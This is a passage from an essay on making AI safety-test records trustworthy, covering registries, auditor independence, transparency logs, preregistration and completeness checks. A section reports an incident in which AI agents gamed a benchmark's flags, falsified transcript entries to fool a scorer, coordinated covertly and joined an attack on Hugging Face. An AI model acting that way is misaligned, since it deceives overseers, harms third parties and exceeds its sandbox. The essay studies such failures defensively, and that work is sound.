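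SB 813 comes closer to examination. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Once designated, they report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes to their funding. The law doesn't require these reports to include assessment results, nor does it require any developer to hire such an organisation. Earlier versions of the bill offered an incentive by giving the developer of a certified model a legal defence, or at least a presumption of reasonable care, if the model injured someone, but the final version treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

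New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count Illinois (bill SB 315) among the states with a similar framework.

China has the most extensive filing system. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file the algorithm's type, its uses and a self-assessment with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The regulator publishes a short entry with a filing number, which the company must display, but does not publish the self-assessment. Public generative AI services require a further filing that includes a security assessment, and officials test the models before accepting it. That makes the regulator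 an examining registrar and to some extent an auditor. A foreign customer can look up the filing number but must trust the regulator about the assessments and tests.

### Clinical trials: a registry with unused powers

AI registries are too new to have much of a track record, but medicine has used comparable registries for two decades. Researchers register a trial on a public website such as ClinicalTrials.gov before they know the result, and state which outcomes they will measure. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results there within a year of completion.

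DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial whose results were due under the current rules by September 2019. Of these 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. The Food and Drug Administration could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but had not fined anyone. It issued its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021.

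The COMPare project, also led by Goldacre, examined trials that had been published. His team checked every trial report that appeared in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, 67 in all, comparing the reported outcomes with those the researchers had specified beforehand. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team judged that 58 of the 67 reports needed a correction and wrote to the journals about them. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

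An AI developer could switch measures in the same way, by filing a plan that counts any break-in as a success and then announcing that the model "never kept access for more than an hour". Readers could detect the switch if a registry held the plan. In medicine, though, the journals' editors and reviewers apparently did not compare the plans with the articles, or did not insist on corrections, even though the plans were available.

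I take two lessons from these numbers for an AI registry.

Penalties don't get sponsors to file if the sponsors can see that nobody imposes them. When a registry is public, outsiders can do some of the regulator's work, since neither team needed permission to count late results or compare outcomes. Outsiders can't check California's incident reports this way because the reports are confidential.

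### Companies House: from depository to examiner

A registry that accepts almost any filing can end up holding false records, as the UK's company register did. Until March 2024, Companies House had to accept any filing that was complete and in the right form, and had little power to question whether it was true. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register's data on company owners and found about 4,000 whose listed age was under two, including one whose listed birth date was in the future.

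The first person convicted of filing false information on the UK company register was Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had been trying to expose how easily it accepted false entries. In 2013 he registered a company and listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director without Cable's knowledge, then told him about it. He later did something similar with other politicians. In 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000. The register had accepted the entries without difficulty, and the authorities knew about them because Brewer had told them.

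Since 4 March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has given Companies House new powers to query suspicious information, demand evidence, reject filings and remove false entries. In November 2025 it began requiring identity checks for new directors and gave existing directors a year to comply. It has removed tens of thousands of addresses that companies were using without permission or that didn't meet the new rules.

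Removals show that the new powers are in use, but not how many false entries remain. An identity check establishes only that a director exists, not that he runs the company or that its accounts are honest. For AI records, the equivalent reform would let a registrar ask the developer for the 20 transcripts when a total looked odd. This would deter careless filings and some dishonest ones, but finding a well-made false transcript would still take an auditor.

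### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.

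Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements.

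California's rules deal with only part of this problem. SB 813 lets a developer pay its assessor at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from examining their own work, and from using staff who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. But a developer can still choose its auditor and drop one that finds too many problems. An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have stopped auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit.

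The pool of experts is small enough that longer bans would be a problem. One of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the paper's advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a state that excluded everyone with a recent connection to a developer might have trouble finding an auditor who could judge a break-in test.

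In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when they move to or from AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for an oversight body like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. Several of the contributors work at organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from this scheme, although its stricter rules would bind them too.

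### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell a light check from a deep one.

AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At this end of the scale, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. In the running example, an auditor might repeat the break-in test but take the developer's word that it had supplied the version intended for release.

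At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the risks of the whole organisation. An auditor might interview the engineers and read the minutes of the release decision. Records of how the company used its computers might reveal other batches of runs.

At AAL-3 auditors would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and recommend research and early trials. By their account, no audit in 2026 can rule out that a determined developer has deceived its auditor about the 20-run test.

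Audits also go out of date. A conclusion might be wrong within days if the developer retrains the model or changes its safety filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Matching hardware attestations would let a customer's software check whether the conditions still hold.

### A keeper that can fail, and one that can act

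The usual objection to all these institutions is that each is a single point of failure. A registrar can lose a record, take a bribe or give in to pressure from a minister. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, shredded documents about its client Enron in 2001 and had stopped auditing US public companies by the end of August 2002. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years but has no rule for what happens to it if the auditor closes. With a witnessed log, by contrast, several independent parties would have to cheat for different readers to see different versions of it.

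Defenders of institutions can reply that a log can't compel a developer to file anything, inspect a laboratory, fine anyone for lying or order a correction, and that it would keep a false document unchanged. An EU authority can demand the technical documentation, California's attorney general can sue, and Companies House can remove a false entry. An importer in the EU that has good reason to think a high-risk system comes with falsified documents must not put it on the market until the problem is fixed.

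The reply is convincing for truth and completeness, because somebody has to investigate those. It is much weaker for integrity, time and consistency, because a regulator's power to fine developers is no reason to trust its own database. The clinical-trial figures also show that enforcement powers achieve little when regulators don't use them. An institution that can act and keeps records outsiders can check would largely answer both complaints.

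### A registry that publishes its own log

A registry can get there by putting its filings in a transparency log. Suppose the state sets up a registry for safety tests. For filing number *i*, it computes a salted hash of the document, *c*ᵢ, and adds the entry

*e*ᵢ = (*i*, *t*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

to the log, where *t*ᵢ is the time and *d*ᵢ is the registrar's decision, such as "accepted", "refused" or "amends filing 640". Outside witnesses sign each new log head. The developer receives the salt and an inclusion proof as its receipt, and the document itself stays confidential.

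Suppose the developer files its record, which shows 5 successes, as number 812. In June it bribes an official to replace the document with one that shows 2. When a court later hashes the replacement with the salt, the result doesn't match *c*₈₁₂. The official can't change *c*₈₁₂ without contradicting log heads that the witnesses have already signed. He could file the new version openly as an amendment, but then every reader would see that an earlier version existed and when the new one arrived. If he destroys the original, the registry will have an entry it can't produce a document for, and anyone who kept a copy and the salt can prove what the original contained.

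If enough witnesses are honest, people no longer have to trust the registry not to rewrite its files or show different versions to different people. If the witnesses also date their signatures, the registry can't back-date a filing. People still have to trust it to store the documents, keep them confidential and examine them competently. An official could also refuse a filing or leave it out of the log. The developer would notice because it wouldn't get a receipt, but it wouldn't report the problem if it wanted its record to disappear.

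California could use the same method for its incident reports without publishing any of them. If the log showed 43 reports in a year and the anonymised annual summary covered 41, a legislator could ask about the other two. A developer accused of concealing an incident could produce its receipt. To hide the timing of incidents, the office could add entries in regular, padded batches. The software is the easy part, as Valsorda's key directory showed. It would be harder to choose witnesses that don't answer to the state and to assign someone outside the office to compare the log with the annual report.

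## Records that were false when they were made

If a developer files a record with 2 successes when the model had 5, a registry with a witnessed log will preserve the 2, and anyone can later confirm that nobody has altered it. The reasoning is short:

1. A cryptographic log proves that an entry hasn't changed since its keeper logged it.
2. An entry can already be false at that moment.
3. The check takes no input from the laboratory, so it gives the same answer for a false entry as for a true one.

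The proof therefore preserves a falsehood as faithfully as a truth.

A valid proof is still some evidence that the record is true. Suppose the regulator initially gives the record an 80% chance of being true, a 10% chance of having been false from the start, and a 10% chance of having become false through a later edit. Once the proof rules out the edit, the chance that the record is true rises to 80/90, or 89%, but the chance that it was false from the start also rises, to 11%.

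Logging can also discourage developers from recording false figures, because they can't withdraw them later. This works only if someone might discover the truth from another source.

Writers on blockchains call this the oracle problem. An oracle is a service that feeds outside facts to programs on a blockchain. For example, a program might pay farmers when a rain gauge records less than 10 millimetres in a month. If a farmer covers the gauge, thousands of computers will accept the reading of zero, store it permanently and release the payment. They can all recheck the signature and the arithmetic, but they can't check how much rain fell.

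### Transcripts that AI agents falsified

AI agents can make false records too. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, or flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three researchers found when OpenAI let them examine the agents' records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

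Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving them. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI ran no such check, yet this belief led many of them to try to make their transcripts look right.

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), agents falsified entries, so the transcript doesn't match what their commands really did. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. They think the true share is somewhat higher, because their automated search missed several cases they knew about. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but acknowledge that a good enough forgery might be undetectable from the transcript.

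Agents also tried to rewrite existing entries in their transcripts. Some edited log files they could reach, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these edits had no effect. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry. If OpenAI had linked the entries with hashes, the chain would have passed every check even with the false entries in it.

In the 20-run test, a model with the same ability could make a successful break-in look like a failed one. The ExploitGym incident shows that a developer can sign a false transcript in good faith. It isn't evidence that the agents would hide a dangerous skill from a regulator, because they were trying to appear successful and rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people.

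### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI told them were unredacted, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The investigation was originally planned for two days. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with up to about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They discovered the successful falsification only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much larger set, and would have missed it if the investigation had ended on schedule.

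The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, such as by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours out. A separate check was useful because most of the known times came from command outputs, which some agents had falsified elsewhere. OpenAI's exact times for 20 sample actions agreed with the estimates to within a few minutes.

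Most of the transcripts were too long to read in full, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators checked samples by hand and found several errors, but they can't rule out that the model misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had over 100. The investigators kept the right to say whether the redactions mattered, and stated that they had noted every other redaction important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

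Wijk and colleagues say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". The case that its terms were too narrow can start from METR's own earlier proposal for such investigations, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| Access that METR had called for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
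| Complete transcripts or test environments | Transcripts with a little over 90% of the message-board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The end date matters especially for the transcripts, because OpenAI reported that agents got further into its own systems between 13 and 19 July, and the investigators can't rule out that some agents altered earlier records then.

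Both judgements seem fair. Few outsiders have had this much access to a company's raw records so soon after an incident, and without that access the false entries might never have become public. But a regulator can't learn from the investigation whether agents falsify transcripts in OpenAI's other tests, which anyone relying on a safety record would most want to know.

### Moving the recorder

Recording from outside the system under test helps, but it can still produce false records. OpenAI's transcripts came from a recorder that was separate from the files that agents could edit, so the investigators found no rewritten entries. The recorder still stored false results because it relied on information that passed through parts of the system that agents could alter.

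*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) builds a recorder of this kind for people who run AI agents on their own computers. The title refers to the principle that they should have a right to a complete, checkable record of what those agents do. Each agent submits its actions to a separate program, PunkGo, which checks the agent's permissions, deducts an amount from its budget and can hold an action until a person approves it. PunkGo then adds the action to a hash tree and returns a receipt.

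On a desktop computer, this took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second. An inclusion proof from a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes. When Zhang bypassed PunkGo and changed a stored entry directly, the proof for that entry failed, as it should.

These results concern integrity. An agent runs commands outside PunkGo, then reports each outcome with hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the report's format, but not whether the hashes were computed from real data. Zhang concedes that it records what agents claim to have done, which may not be what happened. PunkGo also can't stop someone with full control of the computer from editing the stored data and rebuilding the tree. In the 20-run test, that person would be the developer. Hardware attestation could show which recording program was running, but that program would still accept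 a false report.

A recorder is more useful if it observes the effect of an action directly. In the 20-run test, an outside assessor could run the practice network and collect its login records. But a model that breaks in may gain control of the machine that records the break-in, so the network should immediately send each entry to another machine over a one-way connection. Entries sent before the model took control would remain reliable, even if later ones didn't.

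### Comparing the attacker's records with the victim's

A second record helps if the two records are unlikely to be wrong together. Suppose each of two recorders has a 10% chance of logging a successful break-in as a failure. If their errors are independent, the chance that both log it wrongly is 1%, but if both take their data from the same compromised machine, that chance may still be 10%.

Records from parties with opposed interests are especially valuable because neither party has a reason to support the other's false account. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim had its own logs and OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts. The victim's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder (Kuan had given five days).

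At first nobody knew that these records described the same event. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

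The comparison then helped to establish when the attack ended. OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to 13 July, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders that day, and the transcripts show agents losing their access. The two companies might disagree about blame, but both benefit from an early end date because it makes OpenAI's attack look shorter and Hugging Face's response look faster, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The transcripts include details that would be hard to invent, such as agents trying to work out why their credentials had stopped working, but they also came from OpenAI.

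The transcripts also contained evidence of the agents' motives, whereas Hugging Face's logs could show only what the agents did on its servers. Before the investigators published, The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to steal test solutions. The transcripts pointed mainly to a different motive. The agents could already produce the flags, and most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

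Investigators could learn this from partly falsified transcripts because the agents hadn't tried to disguise their reasoning, apparently assuming that the scorer wouldn't read it. An agent might falsify a result and then, in the next line, express delight that it had worked. This check would stop working if future agents learned to disguise their reasoning too.

Wijk and colleagues also compared the transcripts with the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the action that produced each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely or certain author for another 6, leaving 1 unexplained. This makes large-scale fabrication in either set of records unlikely, although both came from OpenAI.

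### AIREP's separate records for each step

AIREP, the evidence format that Abak proposes, is designed for such comparisons. It separates four kinds of record that an ordinary log might merge into one line, such as "the system stopped the agent". A decision record covers what someone authorised. A control record covers whether an instruction was sent or received. An execution record covers what a machine did in response, and an effect record covers what someone observed afterwards. None implies the next. For example, an instruction to stop an agent can be sent but never arrive, or arrive but fail to stop anything.

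Let *D*_auth be the hash of the authorised action and *D*_exec the hash of the action that the machine reports having carried out. The software that compares the records checks whether

*D*_auth = *D*_exec.

If the head of safety authorised a test of the release model and the test server reports a weaker one, the hashes differ and the check fails. If there is no execution record, the software reports missing evidence instead of passing the check. It also has separate results for checks it couldn't carry out and for conflicting evidence. A single failed check makes the overall result a failure, and any gap makes it incomplete.

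Two matching hashes show only that two records agree. A developer who controls all four records can write four false ones that agree with each other. AIREP therefore treats an observer as independent only if it has a different identity and key from the party that acted and the reader's policy accepts it as independent. For the 20-run test, the effect record should come from the assessor who runs the practice network.

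Abak reports that all 54 commands in the software's release check succeeded. A verifier written by an outside programmer gave the expected answer in 17 of 18 cases, and Abak attributes the exception to a mistake in the expected answers. He also tried the format on 11 invented scenarios based on an existing AI agent, including one in which the authorised and executed actions differed. These tests show that the software follows its specification. Nobody has measured how often it would expose a false record in real use, or how well it handles large numbers of records.

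### Repeating the test and watching it

An auditor can also run the test again. Twenty more runs are too few to settle much, but 100 are usually enough to distinguish a model that succeeds in breaking in 10% of the time from one that succeeds 25% of the time. If the auditor treats 17 or more successful break-ins as evidence of the higher rate, the chance of a wrong answer is about 2%, whichever rate is true.

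The repeat has to avoid whatever made the first record false. If the scoring script counts successes as failures, it will do so in all 100 runs, and a model that falsified its transcript once may do it again. The auditor needs her own script and her own way of observing the network. She also needs the original model, which may no longer be available. OpenAI's investigators couldn't rerun the main model from the July incident, and reproducing the conditions would have meant launching thousands of agents at once.

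Having an auditor present during the original test avoids that problem. She can hash the model's files before the first run, inspect the practice network after each run, and record the result before anyone at the developer processes it. But she could still miss what the model does. OpenAI's own researchers were running the ExploitGym tests, and according to Forlini, the company's monitoring didn't alert them to what the agents were doing. An auditor can follow 20 runs in one network far more easily than tens of thousands of agents, provided that she checks the machines as well as the transcripts.

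She could also test the recorder by breaking into the practice network herself, during a run she picks in secret and by a route she knows will work. If the final record doesn't show a break-in, the recorder is missing successful break-ins, and nobody should rely on its other entries. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no current audit can rule out deception by a determined company.

### Penalties for false statements

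California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A signed log makes such a law easier to enforce because it establishes what the developer stated, but the regulator still needs other evidence to prove the statement false.

The penalty needed to deter lying depends on how likely someone is to find that evidence. Suppose an honest result would delay a release and cost the developer $10 million. If there is a 5% chance that someone will discover a lie, the penalty must exceed $200 million for lying to cost more than honesty on average. If independent recorders and auditors raise the chance to 50%, a penalty above $20 million is enough. Penalties therefore work best alongside the other remedies.

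They would also strengthen the assurances that investigators have to accept without proof. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted and missing no critical steps from the period between 26 June and 6 July. The company would have more reason to check such statements carefully if a false one carried a fine.

A ban on lying doesn't cover honest mistakes or false entries that a model writes without its developer's knowledge. Fining developers for every such entry would give them a reason not to look. A better rule would require developers to check their transcripts for falsification, and penalise those that find a false entry but don't correct the record within a fixed time.

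## Records that were never made or never shown

Penalties for false entries may not apply to a developer whose entries are all true. Suppose staff run the break-in test 60 times and file only the 20 runs in which the model did worst. Every transcript is genuine and every score is correct, but the file is misleading because it omits the other 40 runs.

To judge whether a file is complete, readers need a rule for which events must be recorded. The rule should settle, for example, whether a rehearsal or a run that crashed after a minute counts as a run of the test. If nobody settles this beforehand, the developer can settle it afterwards in its own favour.

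Records can go missing in three ways.

| What happened | In the 20-run test | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted an entry after logging it | Run 7 was in the log on Monday but not on Friday | A log head from Monday that an outsider kept |
| The developer logged an entry but withheld it from the reader | The log contains 20 runs, and the regulator receives 19 | The log's size, if the reader knows it |
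| Nobody logged the event | Staff switched the recorder off for 40 of 60 runs | Nothing in the log |

### What numbers and log heads expose

Suppose the log has 22 entries: the test plan, the 20 runs and the release approval. A witness has signed the log head at size 22. If the developer deletes run 7, the remaining 21 entries no longer match that head. If the developer keeps the entry but leaves it out of the regulator's copy, the regulator can see that one is missing, because the copy has 21 entries and the signed size is 22. Once the regulator has all 22, it can recompute the head to confirm that they are the entries that were in the log when the witness signed.

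Counting one developer's entries is harder in a log that several developers share, because the log's size is the total for all of them. A transparency service could solve this by requiring each developer to number its own entries and refusing entry 44 until it has received entry 43. A customer who receives entries 42 and 44 would then know to ask for 43.

Numbering records exposes a missing one only if the numbers are consecutive. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a proposal for records of automated decisions, suggests detecting gaps with either sequence numbers or UUID version 7 identifiers. But these UUIDs combine the time with random digits, so removing one leaves no visible gap.

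Sequence numbers and log heads cannot reveal an event that never reached the recorder, because the next event takes the next number and leaves no gap. In an early version of the framework, Kamimura promises that auditors can prove they have received all records, and relies on hash-tree proofs and sequence numbers for this. These can show only that the auditor has everything in the log.

Logs can also be incomplete without anyone cheating. Kuan told Help Net Security, for its article on halo-record, that Hugging Face reported that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved after the July intrusion.

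### One false pass in 20 runs

Suppose the new model is dangerous and breaks into the practice network on 95% of attempts. On the other 5% it gets stuck, and anyone who saw only that run would think it harmless. If a single run decides the result, each run has a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass in 20 independent runs is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer signs and logs only the run that passed. With 59 runs, the chance of getting a passing run to log rises above 95%. The signature is valid, the timestamp is accurate, and honest witnesses have signed the log head. If the test ran in a trusted execution environment, the chip correctly confirms which model and test program the machine loaded. Every cryptographic check succeeds, and every statement in the record is true.

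A record loses most of its value as evidence if the developer can choose which test run to show. Suppose a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 5% of the time. If the developer runs the test once, the safe model is 19 times as likely to pass. If the developer can choose from 20 runs, the safe model is almost certain to pass at least once and the dangerous one has a 64% chance, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. The reader sees the same record in both cases and can't tell which ratio applies.

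The staff may not intend to deceive anyone. An engineer who sees the model break in might suspect a fault in the practice network, adjust it and rerun the test, then stop at the first reassuring result because nothing seems to need fixing.

AI companies have selected results this way on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's operators let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had as many as 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The company began the study after noticing that the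 site showed visitors Cohere's model less often than rivals' models.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions that a company can test at once. Both are feasible because the operators already know about every submission, and the withheld scores were recorded but not published. Outsiders could also study the site directly, and the researchers' data included about 5,800 battles that they had collected from it. A break-in test inside a developer's laboratory has no such operator, and outsiders can't study it directly.

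### Registering the plan first

If the developer registers its test plan and the number of runs before it knows any results, readers know how many results to expect. For example, if the plan specifies one batch of 20 numbered runs with results due by a fixed date, readers can easily tell if the result of run 7 is missing after that date.

The plan has to cover much more than the number of runs. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that trying another set-up takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas experiments on people are slow and expensive enough to discourage endless attempts. She simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to influence a later estimate, varying the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other reasonable choices. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring,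 none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

Vaccaro's template therefore requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on tokens and retries, the grounds for excluding a response, and the rule for interpreting the result. Exclusions and retries matter particularly in the 20-run test. Suppose the model breaks in on 5 runs. Staff notice that the network was slow in 3 of those, so they declare them invalid and repeat them. The model fails all 3 repeats. The record now shows 2 successes in 20 runs, and staff can defend each decision. A plan that names the grounds for exclusion in advance and requires staff to log the excluded runs would make these replacements visible.

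Registration doesn't stop staff from rehearsing in secret, but if a false pass is pure luck, rehearsing leaves the registered run's chance of one at 5%, provided staff can't submit an old transcript in its place. The regulator can prevent that by waiting until after registration to send a random number for use in the practice network's passwords. The developer could still make repeated attempts between receiving the number and the deadline. If a run takes an hour and the deadline is a day away, ten machines could make 240 attempts, which are almost certain to produce a false pass. A short deadline reduces this risk, and an assessor in the room reduces it further.

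Rehearsals are more useful for finding conditions in which the model really does perform worse, such as a short time limit or an unhelpful prompt, because it will also perform worse under those conditions in the registered run. Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. She writes that trying fifteen prompts isn't necessarily misconduct, but that readers need to know about it. A regulator would still have to rely on the developer's own account of this history.

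A developer could also register several plans and report only the test that went well. To prevent this, all plans should go into one registry that lists them by developer and counts a plan as a failed test if no result is reported by the deadline. Someone also has to compare the reports with the plans, which medical journals often failed to do for clinical trials.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", but two reporting standards encourage it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this, either publicly or with a credible third party. The wording apparently allows a developer to meet this condition by stating that it registered nothing. *Evaluation Cards*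 (2026) includes a question about whether developers had a publicly verifiable or timestamped plan before they built the test.

A legal duty would do more than a reporting standard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with a verification authority. Anyone who then did restricted research would either have registered it, and could blame the authority's classification, or have bypassed registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. Under a similar rule for safety tests, a regulator who learned of 40 unregistered runs wouldn't have to prove that staff had hidden them because of their results. Slow registration could discourage useful informal testing, so the test software should register each run automatically when the run starts.

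### Counting attempts and outcomes

Tokachi Kamimura's VeritasChain Standards Organization, a Japanese non-profit, has proposed a counting rule for AI systems that generate text or images. It belongs to CAP-SRP, a profile (a version for one field) of the VAP framework. The software logs each request before any safety check begins and logs the outcome afterwards. The totals should satisfy

attempts = outputs + refusals + errors

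VeritasChain Standards Organization's press release *CAP-SRP v0.1.0 Released* (2026) claims that checking whether logged requests equal outputs plus refusals plus errors detects missing or manipulated records in any time window. Suppose an image service logs 1,000 requests, which lead to 940 outputs, 50 refusals and 10 errors. If an employee deletes the records of 5 harmful outputs, the outcomes add up to only 995 and the check fails. If the employee also deletes the 5 matching requests, both totals are 995 and the check passes. It also passes if the software never logged those 5 requests or their outputs.

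A later specification, Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (2026), concedes both points. Detecting the removal of matching pairs requires a commitment to the whole set of records, such as a transparency log's head, and detecting unlogged attempts requires something outside the specification. For the latter, Kamimura mentions trusted execution environments but adds that they don't by themselves establish that the system logged every request.

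The specification also requires each outcome to refer to exactly one attempt. Comparing total attempts with total outcomes is a weaker check, since an attempt with no outcome and an invented outcome with no attempt would cancel out. It can also cause false alarms, because a request that arrives at 23:59 and finishes at 00:01 makes the two totals differ on both days.

An operator can also remove awkward pairs before it registers its logs with a transparency service. In the specification's basic option, it keeps the records locally and registers them about once a day, which leaves time for this. In the strictest option, it registers them within seconds.

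For the break-in test, the rule would be that the number of runs started must equal the total of break-ins, failures and errors. If the software registers each run with an outside log as soon as it starts, staff can't drop the run undetected after seeing its result, but they could still relabel the result. If the model broke in on 5 of 20 runs and staff recorded 3 of those 5 as technical errors, the records would show 2 break-ins, 15 failures and 3 errors, which still add up to 20. A regulator should therefore read the transcripts of runs marked as errors first.

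Kamimura knows of no implementation of the rule outside his own organisation and reports that no court, regulator or auditor has yet accepted a set of these records as evidence.

### Signed statements of completeness

In *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, Reilly (2026) proposes that an organisation regularly sign a statement about how complete its register of AI systems is. Like Kamimura's specifications, this is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months. These drafts are personal proposals, not standards, and the task force hasn't endorsed them.

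Reilly's statement covers the parts of the organisation that the register includes, how the organisation looks for unregistered systems, the period covered, any gaps it knows of, the number of active systems, the matching log head, and the role of the person responsible. He recommends a new statement at least every quarter. His register lists systems and major events such as evaluations and incidents, not individual requests, but a developer could make a similar statement about test runs:

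*Between 1 and 31 March we ran the break-in test on this model 20 times. We checked the job scheduler's records for other runs. We did not check engineers' own machines.*

The statement doesn't prove how many runs took place, but it becomes useful if a former employee later produces the transcript of a 21st run. The developer then can't reply that it never claimed to file everything. The regulator has a false signed claim, and may be able to seek a penalty if the law or a contract provides for one. Readers can also use the stated search method to judge how much weight to give the claim. Reilly would treat a register as weak evidence of completeness if it relies only on people declaring their own systems.

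Vague wording could make the statement worthless. If the developer claims to have filed "all formal evaluations", it can call the other 40 runs informal. The regulator should therefore define "run" itself and require the developer to use that definition.

### Counts from outside the log

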